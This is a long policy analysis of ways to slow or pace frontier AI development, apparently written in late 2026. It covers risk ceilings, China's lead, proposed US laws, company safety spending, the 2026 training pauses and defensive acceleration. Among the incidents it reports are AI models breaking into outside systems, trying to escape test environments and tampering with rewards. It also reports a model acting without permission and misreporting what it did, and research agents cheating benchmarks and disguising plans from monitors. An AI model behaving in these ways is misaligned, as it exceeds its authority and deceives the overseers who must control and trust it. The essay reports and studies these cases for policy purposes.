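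In the long run, the group prefers a limit on risk itself. Several outside assessors, again with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will lead to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a set level. In the group's illustration, a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

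The right ceiling on each company's monthly risk depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each adds up to about 42%. If the slowdown makes takeoff a year longer, there are 90 company-months, and the total risk rises to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling just under 0.6%. Even that is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

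A risk ceiling rewards anything that lowers risk, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. Fixed compute shares gain most of their time early, while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is worth most later on. However, a risk estimate is a judgement, and a model that hides its goals from its makers might also hide them from the assessors. Companies would press the assessors to be lenient, and a government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. Fixed shares are cruder, but there is good reason to start with them because a rule that sets the same shares for everyone is much harder to corrupt.

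The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median dates for full automation run from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing today would help, but all want to try a moderate version now, especially a published safety share of 5 to 20%.

### Whether China slows down too

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less to distil and steal. This is its reply to the objection that China would carry on and win. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

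These figures imply that much of China's progress depends on American work. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers would need twelve to reach the current American level unaided, they move at half the American speed on their own. A four-month lead would put them at a third of the American speed, and an eight-month lead at two thirds. The twelve-month figure is a judgement that nobody has been able to test. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign that Chinese companies depend on distillation, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

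Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies could drop to China's own pace and keep most of their lead. Whether this works depends on how copying helps Chinese developers. If copying replaces their research, they do their own work only when there is nothing left to copy. In that case, once China has absorbed what it can already copy, American companies can continue at half speed for a long time and stay ahead.

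Now suppose copying adds to China's own research. China makes half a month of progress each month alone, and each month of American progress gives it another half-month. If the Americans go at half speed, China goes at three-quarters speed. The six-month lead disappears after two years, by which time the Americans have made one year of progress instead of two. If they stop completely, the lead disappears after one year. Either way they gain a year of extra time, which is the six-month lead divided by China's unaided speed of one-half. This result matches the group's estimate that domestic pacing can buy at most a year or so, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

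Weakening China's own research would increase the time gained. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month on the remote-access loophole in its chip controls. If measures like this cut China's unaided research speed from 50% to 40% of America's, the time gained would rise from 12 months to 15.

Because Chinese companies could also read published research, the group would make companies publish only their safety research during a domestic slowdown, whereas AI 2040 would open up all AI research under a treaty. The nine-month rule would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them for their own AI research, which would give distillers early access. But a slow year spent improving security might leave American companies with a longer lead than racing would, because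 China could steal superhuman AI from poorly protected laboratories soon after they built it.

China might also follow the American example because it too wants safe AI. Both countries would then have limits without signing an agreement. The group would adjust the risk ceiling to China's behaviour, lowering it if China regulated and raising it if China sped up. If China came close to dominance, American companies would speed up again.

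This last step is the weakest part of the plan. The companies would abandon their caution when the lead was shortest and the models on both sides were more dangerous than before. Officials would also need to know how far behind China was, and in 2026 estimates of a single model's lag ranged from three to about eight months. The government could stop pacing with half of the lead left, but would then gain only about half as much time.

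### Preparing without slowing down

Some writers would have the government build its ability to act before it imposes any limits. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from five assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some governance because it has military as well as civilian uses. Capable institutions take a long time to build.

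They conclude that governments should acquire information, expertise and flexible legal powers now, and decide about restrictions later. Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, security standards, and legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute. They don't want to leave safety to the market, because competition gives companies a reason to neglect harms to everyone else. But they also reject strict precaution, because rules written in ignorance may be badly designed and could drive developers abroad. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible.

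The AI Futures Project agrees that preparation would help, but thinks the government could order a pause today with almost no preparation. The published safety share is one point on which the two approaches differ. Officials would learn a lot from running such a scheme, but setting aside up to a fifth of a company's compute is more than a negligible burden. Winter and Bullock's approach also leaves open who decides when restrictions should begin. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits might change its mind, or recognise the danger only after AI has passed even more dangerous milestones.

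The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer. AI might still progress much faster than it does now. IFP notes that the evidence for an approaching speed-up is mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, projects in a simple forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but by August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. An agreed threshold could appeal both to people who expect a speed-up and to sceptics, who expect companies never to reach it.

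IFP's 23 recommendations are all preparatory. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, research on verification technology, better intelligence on foreign AI, and tighter chip controls. They are meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. IFP also fears that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with crude policies such as a ban on data centres. Voters have already passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

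OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The evaluations would help officials decide whether to slow AI down, but would not give them the power to do it.

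### A single national project

A government could also take control of frontier development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make an American project of this kind less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. The legal basis might be the Defense Production Act, which the president uses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Officials could require companies to accept government contracts and steer so much of the country's compute to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

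Like the merged project in Plan B, this one would have no domestic rival that could overtake it during a pause. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and at set checkpoints the project would have to show that the next stage was safe before starting it. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to refuse new training runs. Staff would have to report worrying abilities well before they reached the level that required a pause, so that leaders had time to respond.

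The project would still concentrate a lot of power. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures blog, points out that leaders of a government-run race could easily claim that exclusive access to the best models was strategically necessary and that transparency would slow the country down. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes planning in advance how to respond to an attempted power grab inside the project, but a board can do little if the president ignores it and Congress doesn't defend it.

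Leaving several companies in place avoids putting everything under one authority, but IFP warns that one company could also gain great power if its internal models became far more capable than those available to the public. The nine-month rule would narrow that gap, whereas a secret national project would probably widen it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. This is a good argument for government help with security, but officials could provide that help without merging the companies.

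### Reporting duties and limits on pace

No American law limits how fast companies may develop AI. Three states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026. These laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, assess the dangers of their models and take steps to reduce them.

Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the Illinois law requires an outside audit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators in California and New York removed that requirement before their bills became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the three later laws requires this.

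The federal government has no binding frontier safety law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for giving officials access to models before release, and in September company heads signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The government also used its export-control powers in June to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This restricted who could use those models but did not slow the development of new ones.

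The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that separates reporting and auditing from the power to stop a model. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, and the very largest would also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks continuously.

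A separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the model posed such a risk. Companies that violated an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

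This emergency power would be a poor tool for pacing. The Secretary would need evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and there might be none if the model hid its goals. Pacing is meant to start before such evidence exists and apply to every frontier company. But the power applies to models that companies use only internally, which rules about public release don't cover. The outside assessors would also have much of the access needed to check how companies use their compute.

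Other bills would go further. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from it.

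| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reporting or audits | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Published framework; audit optional | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Published framework; audit optional | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Published framework; audit required | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Published framework; audit required | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |
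| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Not its main purpose | Emergency orders to slow or stop a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Not its main purpose | Pause until a federal agency exists |

In the November elections the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new outline, published on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These requirements would give officials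 much more information about how fast AI research is automating itself, but would not limit its speed.

Congress may also set up a body to study the problem. Marsh recommends a joint committee of both houses to investigate what the laboratories are doing, partly because a group of people with different loyalties is harder to capture than a single office. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own areas of responsibility.

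AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the AI industry and encourages companies to police themselves. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect software engineering to be fully automated before then.

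## One developer pays for safety alone

Without a law or an agreement, each AI developer sets its own limits, and one that pays for safety has to work out how much it can spend before its rivals overtake it.

### What a company can buy by itself

Monitoring is one of the cheaper measures. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) that gives its more capable models access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (roughly a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity.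 OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

This is one of the few published measurements of a safety tax. If half of a company's compute goes to monitored work, a 20% overhead on that work raises the total compute bill by 10%. On a fixed budget, the company gets about 9% less work done.

Anthropic has spent more on the quality of its training tasks. A badly built task lets a model earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found that it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all task changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as cheatable rewards, and put them back only after fixing them.

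To find out how much this checking helped, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. It then ran the model through simulations of the summer's hacking incidents, with another AI imitating the outside world. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own rewards and to give advice on making bioweapons to please a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its spending worked, and these were only simulations, but any developer could check its training tasks in this way. The checking was not enough, since Claude models still gained access to three real organisations' systems in tests that Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic admits that its audits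 before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it could afford its current safeguards against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. But it also cites RAND's finding that a company would probably need government help to secure itself against the most capable states.

### How the tax shrinks a lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and the two would progress at the same speed if neither worked on safety. The company devotes a share *x* of its effort to safety and the rival devotes none. If progress is proportional to effort, the company makes 1 − *x* months of progress for every month the rival makes. After *t* months, its lead is 6 − *xt* months.

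| Months elapsed | Lead if *x* = 10% | Lead if *x* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| **3** | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| **6** | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| **9** | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| **12** | 4.8 | 2.4 |

At 10% the lead would last five years, and at 30% it would last 20 months. An American company can count on a lead of at most about two months over its nearest American rival. That lead would last 20 months at 10% and under seven months at 30%.

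The formula still holds if AI speeds up AI research, as long as each company's speed depends only on how advanced its own AI is. The careful company then follows its rival's path at 1 − *x* times the pace. But, as in a late pause, each month of lead is worth more when AI speeds up research.

The company may lose less of its lead than the formula implies, because extra staff and chips usually bring diminishing returns. If progress rises with the square root of effort, moving 30% of that effort to safety slows the company by only 16%, and it ends the year with a lead of about four months. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that cheats less in training is more reliable afterwards.

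On the other hand, part of the tax is lost performance, which a share of effort doesn't measure. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A developer that insists on obedience may have to sell a model that gives up more easily, and some customers will prefer a rival's.

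### A plan for one responsible developer

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) for a company in this position. He calls it an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation. The paper follows a fictional responsible developer, Magma, which has to divide its resources among staying at the frontier, making its own AI safe and influencing everyone else.

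Magma changes how it divides its resources when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially. Before then, it scales up its models aggressively and spends most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building very strong security. Afterwards, it gives safety work a much larger share and works towards a handoff, a long coordinated pause or its own exit from the race.

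For example, with invented shares, if Magma spends 5% of its effort on safety for nine months and 60% for the next three, the formula above gives a loss of 0.45 + 1.8 = 2.25 months of its lead over the year. A steady share of about 19% would lose the same amount, but this schedule puts four fifths of the safety effort in the last three months, when AI can help with it most.

Preparation has to start early because some of it can't be hurried. For example, a company that waits to improve its security until its models are worth stealing may already have lost them. In April, Anthropic similarly concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

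The plan's weakness is its aggressive scaling, which brings the dangerous period closer for everyone and which a less responsible company could easily use as an excuse. Magma also has to notice when the first stage ends, which may be happening now. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. On Clymer's schedule, a company in Anthropic's position should be close to moving a large part of its effort into safety.

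### Safety research done by AI

A company could devote a smaller share of its effort to safety if AI did more of the research. If AI made each unit of safety effort three times as productive, a 10% share would achieve what a 30% share achieves now. In the example above, the company would end the year with a lead of 4.8 months instead of 2.4. Its rival would also use AI to speed up its own capability research, so this helps only if AI is about as good at safety research as at capability research.

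The most detailed test of this so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in August 2026. It covers ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

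Chen and colleagues took several precautions against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor, also running Claude, read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had not been working on, and were still effective on models up to 4.7 times as large.

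For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

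Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher costs $150 an hour. A full run of five agents for 48 hours would cost up to $960, plus the chips for training, while a full day from one researcher would cost $1,200. The agents make far more attempts for a similar price, and a company can start another run whenever it likes, whereas experienced alignment researchers are scarce.

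The study may have missed part of the safety tax. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The methods still passed the check because the test was too small to detect losses below about 11 to 13 points. So they may well make a model noticeably worse at its job.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model improve a stronger one, which is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of it. The best of its 50-odd attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full procedure. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples made from simple templates and public data. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was improving,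 at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would survive the long reinforcement learning that comes later, where Anthropic thinks much of the trouble starts.

The monitors caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 methods. Most of these agents re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier score, while a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a reported result, but a scheming model would be more careful than these agents, which didn't try hard to hide their cheating and often revealed it in their written reasoning.

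All ten faults already had benchmarks, but Kokotajlo's main worry is a model that hides its goals. Nobody has a reliable measure of that, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect the harder faults to appear only in tasks that take days to run, so automated safety research could get slower as models improve while capability research keeps its quick feedback. For now, AI seems able to take over much of the routine repair work, which would free human researchers for the rest.

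### The pauses of 2026

Companies also lose time to safety when they stop work. Anthropic did so on a small scale before any public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze its training tasks, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Most teams had finished their security work by early summer.

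After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them restart one by one under tighter controls. It later paused parts of the work on its next model, Astra, after finding early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

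Anthropic had meanwhile stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026) noted that it was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a step. Neither company probably lost much ground to the other, because both paused in the same summer. The timing was luck rather than agreement, since each was responding to its own models' misbehaviour. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

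The next pause came within three weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That was much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rules gave staff to rule out a false alarm in urgent cases. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

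OpenAI resumed advanced AI training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

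The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, during the same pause, but OpenAI said that a different model had caused the incident. OpenAI's testers had found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes acted without permission and inaccurately reported what it had done. The decision slowed OpenAI's sales more than its research, because the company gave up the income from a release but kept refining the underlying model, which may become part of a later version.

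The longest delay so far is Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 11.5% of a year, so a developer that stopped completely for that long would lose about as much lead as it would with the 10% share in the example. Anthropic's stop is only partial, because smaller research runs continue.

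No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model. Amodei wrote that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, which has caused "costly delays" less than two weeks after its shares began trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

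Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to investors' demand for quick releases. The AI Futures Project's version would require a nine-month wait.

Rivals have not visibly taken advantage of any of these pauses, though some have kept working. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Every pause in 2026 was partial and, so far, no longer than about six weeks. These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks and stay near the front, but no company has yet tried a pause longer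 than its lead over the next one.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's delay was more voluntary than it would have been a year earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, was published in September 2023 and committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

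Under the new version of its policy, Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, mainly the ones it already has, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, have become recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart in the spring of 2026, so Anthropic would rarely have had a clear lead. In practice, the stronger safeguards therefore depend on other companies' choices.

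The old policy began with strict safeguards, but a footnote let Anthropic lower them if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which competition would have to tighten.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, its danger thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in. Second, the American government has become less interested in AI safety than Anthropic expected in 2023. Third, a single company may be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement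 to Business Insider.

Williams and Freund add two arguments based on the policy itself. A company that stops while less careful rivals continue loses its ability to do useful safety research. And a rule that requires a costly pause at a threshold gives the company a reason to deny reaching it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic went back on a commitment not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. The policy's main advocate, Holden Karnofsky, wasn't at the company when it made the promises. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. They think dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that calls the risk too high while Anthropic proceeds anyway won't have the same effect.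 They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the regular risk reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

They came to a more favourable view because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. This is reasonable, but it understates the loss. A public promise, even one with an escape clause, gives employees and journalists something specific to hold a company to. Under the new policy, Anthropic can delay a model, as it did in November, but it is equally free not to.

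In his November essay, Amodei also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Such laws would hold every developer to a rule similar to the one Anthropic dropped for itself in February. Williams and Freund had argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation, and it now seems to be doing so.

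### When the work protects everyone

Anthropic's case for staying in the race relies on its safety research being useful outside the company. That depends on whether rivals adopt it, and a rival will weigh the cost of doing so against the danger it sees.

A rival that cares only about a safe win of its own might have a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 40% chance of disaster. Its chance of a safe win is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If a new method would cut the risk of disaster to 10% but slow the rival down, the rival gains by adopting it as long as it loses less than about 17 percentage points of its chance of winning. If the rival believes that its risk is only 4%, and that the method would cut this to 1%, it would give up at most about 1.5 points. A rival that doubts the danger will therefore use only methods that barely reduce its chance of winning, however well they work.

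Some safety work from 2026 is nearly that cheap. Sonnet 5's best method needed only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic has published the software that runs its automated researchers so other developers can use it on their own models. Anthropic's own policy sets a similar condition, committing the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. A company short of chips is less likely to adopt a monitoring system that uses a fifth as much compute as the systems it monitors.

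Information about failures is even easier to use. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic responded by reviewing its own tests and found three cases of Claude entering real systems without permission. OpenAI also shared details that Anthropic used to build its simulations. Neither company had to slow down to help the other, though admitting to such incidents has drawbacks.

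Other safety spending mostly benefits the company that pays for it. OpenAI's stronger test environments do nothing to contain a model in a Chinese data centre. Better protection for model weights helps others a little by keeping dangerous models away from thieves, but a rival that builds its own model gains nothing from it. The automated researchers that Anthropic has given away can only work on faults that people know how to measure. A rival could use them to improve its model's scores on honesty benchmarks and still not notice that the model was hiding its goals.

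## Building defences faster than threats

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims to protect the potential targets of an attack. Pauses, laws and safety budgets work by changing what AI developers do, so they fail against a developer who ignores them. But a virus spreads poorly in a building that filters its air well, regardless of who made the virus or which treaties their government signed. This approach doesn't require rivals to agree or anyone to slow down.

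In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, called this idea differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea its current name in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought it brought together many ideas that people often see as in tension.

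A year later, Buterin (2025) explained in *d/acc* that the "d" stands for decentralised and democratic as well as differential and defensive, and described what goes wrong without each part. Speeding up everything leaves the world as easy to attack as before, with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a protector who takes over for good. Building defences under central control makes the central authority itself a danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Only slowing down lets whoever secretly carries on get ahead.

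The argument about cheating is a prisoner's dilemma. Defence mostly avoids this problem, because a country that patches its software or cleans its air benefits whether or not its rival does the same. The exception is a defence that protects a project rivals want to be able to stop, as under deterrence by sabotage.

### Four fields

Buterin sorts defences by the ways an AI might take over the world. The AI could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Physical resilience, such as a dependable power supply, supports the defences against all of these.

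Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, gives airborne disease as his most detailed example. Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies away once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Buterin combines three defences. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can stay at home, might cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune system of the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these multiply to 18, and he puts the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20, which he thinks would be enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

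For measles this is true only near the top of his range. Its R0 is usually put at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut brings it down to 1 or below, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8 and the epidemic continues more slowly. The measures must also reach enough places. Suppose they cut transmission 18-fold in some places and not at all in others. To stop a disease with an R0 of 3, about that of the first strain of Covid, they would have to cover the places where about 71% of infections would otherwise happen. With an R0 of 15, the figure is about 99%. A country could therefore protect itself against something like Covid without reaching everyone, but it would need almost complete coverage against an engineered virus as infectious as measles.

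In Buterin's picture of a pandemic in 2042, filters already provide most of the protection. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that recognises the new virus. About 60% of people wear a mask if the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive themselves. The outbreak disappears in two months, although it might have been five times worse than Covid if it had happened twenty years earlier.

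Early warning is also part of the defence. The standard PCR test copies stretches of genetic material that the tester already knows, so it can't find a virus nobody has seen before. Newer methods that read whatever genetic material is in the air or sewage could find one. An attacker who wanted to infect the whole world quietly would have to evade them.

In cyber security, defenders have a natural advantage because a software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing a product, while an attacker usually has to wait. If both have equally good AI to search with, Buterin expects the company to find the flaws first. He also relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. He expects some flaws to survive because people's intentions are complicated and hard to write down. He expects others to survive in unimportant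 software, where companies would rather use better tools to write more code than safer code. Modeling Cooperation found the same temptation among AI developers, who use cheaper safety to gain extra performance.

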